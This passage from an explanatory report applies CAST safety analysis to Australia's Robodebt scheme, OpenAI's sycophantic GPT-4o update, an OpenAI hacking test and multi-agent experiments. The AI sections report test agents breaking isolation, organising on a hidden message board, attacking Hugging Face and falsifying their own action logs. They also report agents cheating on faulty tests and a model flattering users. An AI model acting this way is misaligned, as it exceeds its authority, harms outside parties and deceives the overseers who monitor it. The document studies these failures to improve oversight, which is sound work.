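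| Correct benefit in each fortnight of unemployment | A$600 | 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150 |
| Benefit paid in each of those fortnights | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | 13 × 450 = A$5,850 |

This person declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of A$5,850. The scheme also imposed a 10% penalty, which would raise the debt to A$6,435.

Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming the full benefit would have the same annual income. The annual total can't distinguish the two people, so calculating more carefully from it couldn't have corrected the error. The department used a process model of annual income to control a benefit that depended on fortnightly income, much as the health-care algorithm used cost in place of medical need. Students were particularly exposed to this error because the academic and tax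 years don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

### The missing check and the shifted burden

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers at the Department of Human Services reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They looked for an explanation in the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required employers to provide details of payments. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and its expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 notifications a week.

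The Royal Commission said the first online version of Robodebt had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). It also called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

But an investigator should be careful about making this the main finding. A 2015 version of the scheme used staff instead of the online system and still averaged people's income if they didn't respond. In 2017 the minister had a manual step restored before any averaging, but over the following three financial years averaging still contributed to roughly 52% to 66% of debts. Officers who apply a wrong rule produce the same wrong debts as software, but more slowly. The earlier officers had prevented errors because they had time to investigate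 and the power to question employers.

Robodebt moved that work to the recipients. They had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful. Letters went to old addresses, and designers left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would respond online.

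If someone did not reply, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. In control terms, the department treated missing feedback as confirmation. It should have known from its 2015 pilot that silence was common, because about 60% of the people in the pilot had not responded. Replying could also be harmful. Some people correctly confirmed their annual income figure but were not warned that the software would then spread it over the year. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

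In 2020, the government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a Royal Commission, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. In June 2021, a court approved a settlement worth at least A$1.8 billion, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022). These totals overlap, so they can't be added together.

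The harm went beyond lost income. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the Commission, which was confident that there had been other such deaths. The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings, but the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

### Warnings that did not change the scheme

The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, while a separate department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law and policy. Officials in both received repeated warnings.

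| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from manual calculations | Work on the proposal accelerated |
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said the way of assessing income would not change |
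| January 2017 | A compliance officer emailed her concerns to the head of Human Services | The head of the department did not engage with them |
| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt | Human Services did not appeal, and continued averaging |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC had almost finished a critical report | Human Services never took delivery of it |
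| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Social Services never had it finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on it alone in November |

The tribunal rulings show how a control can work in individual cases and still fail overall. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but it could not change the rule that produced it. Human Services was supposed to refer important rulings to Social Services, which would then consider an appeal. Instead, Human Services corrected the individual cases and otherwise ignored the decisions. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them.

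The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had a better opportunity to stop the scheme. In early 2017 the Ombudsman asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department first sent only a new opinion, which supported averaging "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials sent the 2014 opinion and falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process. The head of Social Services also wrote, without checking, that the scheme met legal requirements.

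The Ombudsman gave this assurance considerable weight, and his report in April 2017 concluded that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers and both departments then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful, which made Social Services' own assurance look like independent evidence. A diagram with an arrow labelled "Ombudsman's report" would suggest that the government had outside feedback, so an investigator needs to trace where the information in a report came from.

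### Systemic factors behind the warnings

Comparing the controllers' entries suggests that the warnings had common obstacles.

Coordination was poor from the start. The Human Services staff who designed the scheme thought a section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging, when it did so only in specific circumstances. Social Services had the expertise to correct them, but Human Services was reluctant to share information about the proposal, and Social Services usually shared its legal advice only when asked.

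Human Services' legal division also had no reliable way to identify tribunal rulings that affected more than one case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended a system for identifying them, along with better ways for frontline staff to give feedback. Both would have helped, but they probably would not have been enough, because several warnings in the table did reach people senior enough to act on them.

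One official told the Commission about a fear of delivering bad news, and the Commission described a culture that discouraged adverse information. The way those people handled the warnings supports this finding. For example, a draft brief on the disappointing pilot never went to the head of Human Services, and a later head of the department took five weeks to tell the minister about the Solicitor-General's opinion.

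Outside pressure made bad news less welcome. The government wanted budget savings, and the new Minister for Social Services had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Officials had less than five weeks between the minister approving the idea and the Cabinet committee deciding on it. The Commission heard that such deadlines were not unusual. That makes them more important to a CAST team, because the next proposal would face the same pressure.

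The scheme also drifted to some extent. Staff had used averaging for years, but seldom, and usually with the recipient's agreement or other evidence that the person's income was regular. Officials continued to call it a last resort after it had become the automatic result of not replying. The government also extended the scheme twice to cover more years. But the most dangerous change, raising debts from unconfirmed annual figures, came from a decision in 2015 rather than from drift, and calling the whole case drift would hide the point when someone could have refused.

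### What follows from the use of fixed rules

Robodebt's software followed written rules and didn't learn from data, so investigators don't face the difficulties of recovering a neural network's process model. They can read the averaging rule, work out its result for any recipient, and show that it breaks the law. Social Services' lawyers identified the problem from a description of the proposal before any software existed.

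This is a reason to doubt that explainable software is enough to prevent such harm. The Ombudsman's office examined the rules and accepted them, partly because officials had misled it about the law. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, told the minister in a letter that averaging was producing inaccurate debts, but it had no authority to stop the scheme. The Royal Commission recommended making such rules available for expert scrutiny, which would help only if somebody had to respond to what the experts found.

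The Dutch case supports the same conclusion. Only the monitoring list involved models trained on data, while the uncoordinated database and the misread box could have caused harm in an office with no AI. An investigator who began by asking "What went wrong with the algorithm?" would probably have missed both. But neither case shows that the type of software is irrelevant. Robodebt's fixed rule made the same mistake every time, so the government could identify the affected debts and cancel them. If a model had been retrained on its own results, working out which past decisions were wrong would be much harder.

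### Intent and political will

Parts of the Robodebt record are hard to reconcile with CAST's assumption that most people mean well. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff during work on the Cabinet submission in 2015. The other, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

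A flawed process model can't explain the actions of someone who knows the truth and conceals it, and better feedback would not have changed what these officials knew. A diagram that recorded both cases as "inadequate communication" would be misleading, so the analyst should write plainly that an official deceived another controller, and cite the finding.

The analysis can still explain why the deception worked. Budget rules did not require officials to attach legal advice to a proposal, so Cabinet had no easy way to notice that averaging had disappeared from the text. The Ombudsman relied on the departments it was investigating for the documents. The Royal Commission recommended attaching the advice and giving departments a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. Such changes protect against careless officials as well as dishonest ones. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations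 of its own because it thought the earlier ones on the budget process and the Ombudsman, which the government had since implemented, should be sufficient.

Findings about the structure are also more robust than findings about intent. The Royal Commission found that a third official had knowingly taken part in conduct that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect. The anti-corruption body found that the same official had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The two inquiries applied different tests, so their findings don't necessarily conflict, but the recommendation to give the Ombudsman better access to evidence holds under either finding.

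Political will is a harder problem, because it affects which outcomes count as losses. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) describes this problem in its STPA analysis of two Dutch benefit agencies. It points out that system safety developed in fields such as aviation, where people largely agree on what is safe. Benefit agencies must serve citizens but also police them, and must treat people equally but also consider their individual circumstances. The balance between these goals shifts with politics. A focus on efficiency and fraud in the early 2010s contributed to the childcare scandal, which then moved attention back towards care.

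Segeren and colleagues address this by first carrying out an *actor analysis*, which uses documents and interviews to map each organisation's interests, perceptions, resources and formal powers. The analysis showed, for example, that interest groups and the new Dutch algorithm supervisor had little formal power. It helped them decide what to include in the control structure, but it did not resolve the disagreements about values. They listed losses on both sides, including citizens misusing benefits and citizens facing unjust investigations, and found it difficult to write specific safety constraints.

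For Robodebt, the constraint came from the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. A CAST team could conclude that the scheme broke this rule without settling the politics of welfare. It could also ask which controllers were able to enforce the rule against ministers and senior officials who wanted the scheme to continue. In practice, the rule was enforced through the Federal Court, where two recipients challenged their debts in 2019. Human Services avoided a ruling in the first case by recalculating the debt as zero. The second case ended in November 2019 with a settlement and a declaration that averaged income could not prove a debt.

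But an analyst who relies on the law can miss harm that the law permits. Social Services had advised in 2015 that the scheme needed new legislation. If Parliament had passed it, the person in the example above would have legally owed A$5,850, and the agency would have been collecting money only from people who owed it. An analyst could still record the harm by listing recipients' losses separately from breaches of the law. The analyst could then use CAST to show how the new law led to those losses, but not to determine whether the savings were worth them.

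## Language-model and AI agent failures

Lawyers could judge Robodebt's averaging rule from a description, but a language model has no written rule for each reply. The people who release a model rely on tests and ratings to learn how it behaves, and if it can act through tools, they also rely on barriers around it. In one case below, testing did not prevent a release, and in the other, a model broke out of a test. Both CAST analyses are reconstructions from public documents.

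### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

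The hazard was ChatGPT encouraging a user's harmful belief or plan, and the loss would be damage to that person's health or welfare. OpenAI mentions risks to mental health but no particular injury, so its accounts establish the hazard but not the loss. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already contained a written constraint discouraging sycophancy.

In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, software scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

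Changes that look harmless alone can have this effect together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the reply with the higher weighted score.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

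Changing the weights from the first row to the second leaves the honest reply ahead, so testing that change alone would reveal no problem. A second change of the same size puts the flattering reply ahead. OpenAI has not published its real weights and calls its explanation an early assessment. An investigator could test that explanation by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

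### Why the test results looked good

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave generally good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

The trial could not correct the error in training because it relied on similar evidence. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies users preferred, and how much they used the product. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in the trial. Comparing the health-care algorithm's predictions with actual costs would have missed its error for the same reason. A control diagram should show the ratings as one source of feedback, with arrows to both the training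 run and the people approving the release.

People at OpenAI had some of the knowledge they needed. They had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include this work. The weakness of user ratings was also already known. Ezell and colleagues, who use the update as an example in their framework, cite 2023 research on how feedback can reward agreeable answers over correct ones.

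Some of the expert testers who tried the model before release said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh this against the good results, and released the update. It now describes the release as "the wrong call" and writes that it "should've paid closer attention" to the testers. Both statements judge the decision in hindsight. The testers had not named sycophancy as a problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

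To explain the decision, an investigator would need to know how often testers had expressed similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had done so every time, ignoring the doubts was a reasonable habit, as it was for the operator whose tank alarm gave a false warning every month. The investigator would also ask whether testers could delay a release, and what consequences a delay would have had. In its accounts, OpenAI does not identify who made the decision or describe any deadline. It does mention that it expected a fairly subtle update, which may have made vague doubts seem less important.

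Feedback worked much faster after the release. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. They changed its system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good. This gives testers' doubts more weight, but someone still has to decide how strong a vague doubt must be to block a release.

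### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and it carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

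The agents obtained some of Hugging Face's private data and later gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. The loss was therefore one of sensitive information, and the hazard was an agent under test acting on systems outside the test. Each controller's responsibility in the table is an inference from METR's report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

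| Controller | Responsibility | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Solve their own tasks by the permitted route | A safe way to give up on an impossible task |
| Staff running the test | Keep the agents isolated and watch them | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
| On-call security staff | Investigate alerts and stop dangerous runs | Clear rules on when to stop a run |
| Leaders of the July security response | Contain the breach before testing resumed | Earlier observations of the message board |
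| Hugging Face | Protect its own systems | A warning that OpenAI's agents had broken out |

OpenAI could not give that warning in time because it did not know about the attack while it was happening, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out.

OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do, so that it could decide which safeguards they would need in public use. This left isolation as the main protection. OpenAI already used software to monitor the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not that of the agents in this test.

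OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had been improving its monitors with knowledge of this incident, so this shows that a monitor can recognise the attack, not that the version available in early July would have done so.

### Three earlier warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the problem before the attack.

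| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage caused by the agents' heavy use of an internal service | The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |

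Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June decision. An investigator would need to ask the on-call staff what they thought the agents could reach and whether they had authority to stop a costly evaluation.

The July response makes sense if the responders thought this was an ordinary security flaw. They removed the weakness and the exposed passwords, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board. They did not know that agents had spent weeks looking for ways to communicate. By 8 July, agents had found another way and set up a new board. The responders had repaired the service without learning why the agents were misusing it, because the people who had seen the earlier signs were not managing the response.

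OpenAI discovered the break-in only after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced it publicly. In June, the evaluation had continued despite an earlier alert. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

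### Why the agents joined in

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents also had a wrong process model. They had worked out the hidden strings early on, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scoring software would check how they got the strings. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn about this check. OpenAI's version did not include it, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed.

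METR had AI models classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scoring software or information about it, 25 were following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help the group. Some agents had more than one motive. METR did not have time to check these results in detail.

Correcting the mistake about scoring would have removed the main reason for this attack, but the mistake does not explain why the agents thought an attack was acceptable. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway, so it should continue. Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of those that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in.

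None of the agents METR studied tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task, some saw no easy way to do it, and some reported to the message board instead.

OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. It believes the communication started because the models had generalised from training in which agents were allowed to work together. METR's investigation did not cover training, the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's response, so it contains much more about the agents than about the people who controlled them. OpenAI is the main source of information about those people.

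Even the evidence about the agents has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 very long transcripts, and relied heavily on AI models to read them. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in its work and warned that it may have described the agents too charitably.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and test whether planned remedies address the causes. A CAST team would need the same access as those researchers to explain the developers' part in the incident.

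### Drawing a control structure with many agents

In the control structure OpenAI intended, the evaluation software controlled each agent separately, with no links between agents. On the message board, the agents built a second structure that OpenAI had not designed. One long-running agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work traceable to that agent, sometimes through other agents. Many agents were therefore both controllers and controlled processes. Barrett and colleagues note that even a single AI system can have both roles.

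This makes it harder to decide which messages were control actions. The sender of the EchoLeak email had no authority over Copilot, so the email belonged in the diagram as an external input. The agents on the board had no authority from OpenAI either, but they organised their work around words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP". In one case, an agent paused because it doubted that an action was authorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. In another case, an agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner, received a veto and did not send the email.

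The clearest solution is to draw two diagrams, one of the intended structure and one of the structure in practice, and to mark the agents' commands in the second as unauthorised. A diagram with 1,200 boxes would be unreadable, so the analyst can group agents by role, such as coordinators, recruiters and workers. Roles changed as agents reached the end of their runs, so the analyst also needs a version of the diagram for each stage of the attack.

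The second diagram would have many control arrows, but almost none would enforce the safety constraint. Holds and vetoes mostly stopped agents from disrupting one another's work, and not always successfully. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead. An investigator therefore has to check what each command was for, because a group can be well organised without anyone enforcing its limits.

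### Who checks the whole system

Dividing work among agents can also cause harm when the agents use only the channels their designers gave them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one experiment, both had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Each team had a manager that divided the work and eight coders that could not message one another.

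The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. These goals were incompatible because 28 of the 100 patients in the test data had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445. The results therefore show which goal the agents gave up.

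Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Tests of a model alone, or in a team on one task, poorly predicted how a team would behave on another task.

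Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and four points higher after a statistical adjustment for those three behaviours.

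The adjustment supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. They also used an AI model to identify the behaviours in the transcripts, and gave it each run's outcome. The model had to quote evidence for each judgement, but access to the outcomes could still have introduced hindsight bias. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

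The experiments on remedies are more useful to an investigator because the researchers changed the control structure directly. Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor having agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a safety specification written by the manager with a safety lead, a coder that could change any file in the project. This agrees with Leveson's view that a controller needs authority as well as responsibility.

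After an incident involving a team of agents, investigators should therefore ask which agent was responsible for testing the combined result, and whether it could change the other agents' work. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, since the experiments used only Anthropic's models. The comparison also treats a single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, which is a value judgement.

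### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also influence one another through the work they share. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which a total of 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault or submit honest code that failed, but it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade.

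In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, with labels showing whether it had been accepted. The table gives the results for the model that Vaid used most.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contained cheats that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

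The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the record, where other agents could see code that passed the faulty test. A rejection is a control action on the agent that submitted the work, but the record of that work is also an input to every agent that reads it. Investigators should therefore find out what each agent could read, as well as who supervised it.

In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone who received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. An investigator could easily have blamed the first cheats on teamwork and missed the instruction, which came from the people who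 set up the task.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents warned the others that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings had much less effect when the record labelled a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

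These findings fit the Hugging Face attack, in which agents given impossible tasks saw others breaking the rules. But Vaid tested only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments. The behaviour also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so cheating did not always carry over to new work.

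### Agents that pursue their own ends

The Hugging Face agents only partly fit CAST's usual picture of a mistaken controller. They were wrong about the scoring, but many knew the attack was outside their task. The replays of the Mythos 5 incident showed that better information may not stop such an agent.

STAMP can represent an agent's flawed goal, because having a goal is the first of Ashby's conditions for control. The analyst can record the goal as a flaw and trace it to the people who designed the agent's training and scoring. OpenAI, for example, is expanding its use of training scores that reward agents for recognising a broken task or stopping safely.

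"It wanted a high score" can explain almost any action after the event. It doesn't fit all the evidence here, because some agents reduced their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. An analyst should therefore record the goal as an inference, along with the actions that support it and those that don't.

Barrett and colleagues note that STAMP applies to security losses as well as accidents, so analysts can use it when somebody intends harm. The adversary's place in the diagram depends on who can control it. The attacker in EchoLeak was outside the system, but an AI agent that may be working against its operators belongs inside, because the operators train it, set its permissions and can shut it down. Mylius also places the agent inside the system, and includes the creation of unauthorised communication channels among the hazards.

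Feedback needs more scrutiny when the controlled process may be hostile, because an AI agent, unlike a chemical tank, can tamper with the readings about itself. The Hugging Face agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The entries it found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scoring software, not people, but the entries could still have misled a supervisor who relied on those records. For each feedback arrow, the analyst should ask whether the agent could alter or withhold the information, and whether the supervisor had another source to compare it with.

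An agent pursuing a goal can also adapt to a new control, as the Hugging Face agents did when they replaced the erased message board. Closing the route they used is necessary but leaves other routes open. An investigator should also find out who would notice an agent leaving the test by an unknown route, and whether that person could stop it in time.

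## Writing recommendations and judging a finished analysis

In the fifth step of a CAST analysis, investigators turn their findings into an improvement programme. Its recommendations only help if someone carries them out. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide's own auditors reported leaking valves and pipes being cleaned without safety disks, and recommended a more powerful water curtain to contain escaping gas. The plant made none of the changes and nobody followed up, according to Leveson, and people still disagree about whose job that was.

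### From a flaw to a recommendation

A usable recommendation includes the flaw in the control structure, the change that would correct it, an owner with the authority and budget to make the change, and a measure that would show whether the risk has fallen. If the analyst can't name the flaw, the recommendation probably didn't come from the analysis.

The change has to address the reason for the behaviour. For example, investigators often find that staff noticed a problem before an accident but did not use the official reporting system. The usual recommendation is to train staff to use it, but Leveson expects people to drift back to their old habits if the system is slow and awkward. On one large air traffic control project, staff could file a report by copying one extra address into the email they were already writing about the problem.

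In *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, Lea (2025) reviewed earlier research and found that recommendations tended to target people's behaviour more than weaknesses in the system. Lea also found little agreement on how to judge whether a recommendation is effective, so investigators need to choose a measure for each one.

At American Airlines, the business side owns each recommendation and safety engineers track its status on a board (Palyok, 2024, *Best Practices and Lessons Learned Applying CAST*). The airline then checks flight data, observations of crews and voluntary staff reports for an effect. Palyok does not report how often the changes worked, but the arrangement makes it harder for an owner to claim success without evidence.

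If a similar loss happens again, Leveson treats the recurrence itself as something to investigate. The change made after the first loss may not have worked, the organisation may have gradually returned to its old practices, or the first analysis may have missed a factor.

A thorough analysis can produce too many recommendations to carry out at once; Leveson's worked example of a chemical plant has more than 30. She suggests favouring those that would prevent the most future accidents, but adds that no formula can rank them and that politics will always play a part. Ranking can also delay an important fix. In 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. Earlier incidents had revealed a problem in the A300's flight control computers, but because nobody had labelled it a "cause" of those incidents, a modification to fix it was recommended rather than required. China Airlines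 had put off the modification until the computers next needed repair.

### Four recommendations for the health-care algorithm

Walsh and Schulker end their CAST analysis of the algorithm that predicted costs with four recommendations. They give a reason for each but don't assign owners or deadlines. The first two columns of the table below summarise their work, and the last two illustrate what an improvement programme could add.

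| Flaw | Recommendation | Possible owner | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers may not notice bias in the model or its data | Include medical experts and diverse panels in design and review | The manufacturer's medical director | How often a panel's objection changes a design |
| Insurance claims are a poor measure of need | Predict something else, such as active chronic conditions | The manufacturer's head of product | Whether patients with equal scores are equally ill |
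| Doctors, administrators and patients can't see how the model treats different groups | Collect and publish anonymised results | The hospital's administrators | Whether a gap between groups leads to action |
| The algorithm has too much authority over enrolment | Explore other ways to divide the work between doctors and software | The hospital's medical director | How ill the selected patients are under each arrangement |

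Changing the target has the best evidence, because Obermeyer and colleagues had already shown that it reduced the disparity. But the published analysis also explains the engineers' choice partly by the lack of a better measure, and if no better measure existed, the recommendation would be impossible to follow. The new target could also repeat some of the old problem, since a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. The owner should therefore check the new model against something it was not trained on, such as blood test results.

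The expert panels would help only if they could delay a release. Otherwise they would be in the same position as the testers who thought the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. Published results are useful feedback, but someone has to be responsible for reading them. "Explore" is the weakest verb in the recommendations, because a hospital could hold one meeting about alternatives and claim to have complied.

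The recommendations do not address flaws in the number of places in the programme, the thresholds for enrolment, or what the manufacturer must tell hospitals about the model's target. They also do not help patients who have already missed out. No recommendation is addressed to a regulator, even though the rest of the industry was also predicting cost. This may be because the published diagram shows nobody above the hospital's administrators and the engineers.

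### Six recommendations after the Tempe crash

The NTSB addressed each of its six recommendations to a named organisation, and the table groups them by recipient. The closing dates come from the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, as it stood in August 2026.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Flaw | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal regulator | Require developers to submit safety self-assessments, and evaluate them | Nobody at federal level checked test programmes | No date listed |
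| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crash risks and inattentive operators, and have experts review it | The state knew almost nothing about the tests | No date listed |
| The association of state vehicle administrators | Tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same | Other states could have the same gap | December 2020 |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Finish introducing a safety management system | Poor risk assessment and oversight of operators | April 2024 |

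The closing of a recommendation does not show that the recipient did what the NTSB wanted. By 2024, another developer had bought Uber's unit. A company can disappear or change hands before it finishes a long programme of work, so investigators should also find someone outside the company to take responsibility for acting on the lesson.

None of the six recommendations is to change the driving software. This is understandable in Uber's case, because the company had already changed how the software tracked people and braked. It had also added a second operator and hired a safety director, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). But other developers could have made the same mistakes, and the NTSB did not recommend that they check whether their software discards an object's history. It also did not recommend that test cars keep a working emergency brake when developers switch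 off the manufacturer's.

The NTSB's later summary includes the claim that a safety management system "would have addressed all the issues that presented a safety risk". This claim is too strong. Such a system gives people a process for finding hazards, but they could still overlook a flaw as obscure as the lost tracking history. They would be more likely to notice the unwatched recordings and the missing second operator.

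NHTSA (2020) declined to make self-assessments mandatory. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that a voluntary approach was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. The NTSB could not overrule NHTSA. Axios' *NTSB warns about lax oversight of new car tech* (2020) points out that the NTSB has no enforcement powers and that NHTSA and Tesla had ignored its recommendations before.

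An owner can therefore have the authority to make a change and still refuse. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on CAST tell analysts to follow up on changes that don't work by asking "If not, why not?", and the same question is useful after a refusal. NHTSA said it refused because there were no agreed criteria, so a better second recommendation might be to develop those criteria by a set date. The NTSB had also sensibly written to Arizona and the other states, with mixed results. It reports that some states now require developers to manage the risks of testing, but that many do not and that there is still no federal requirement.

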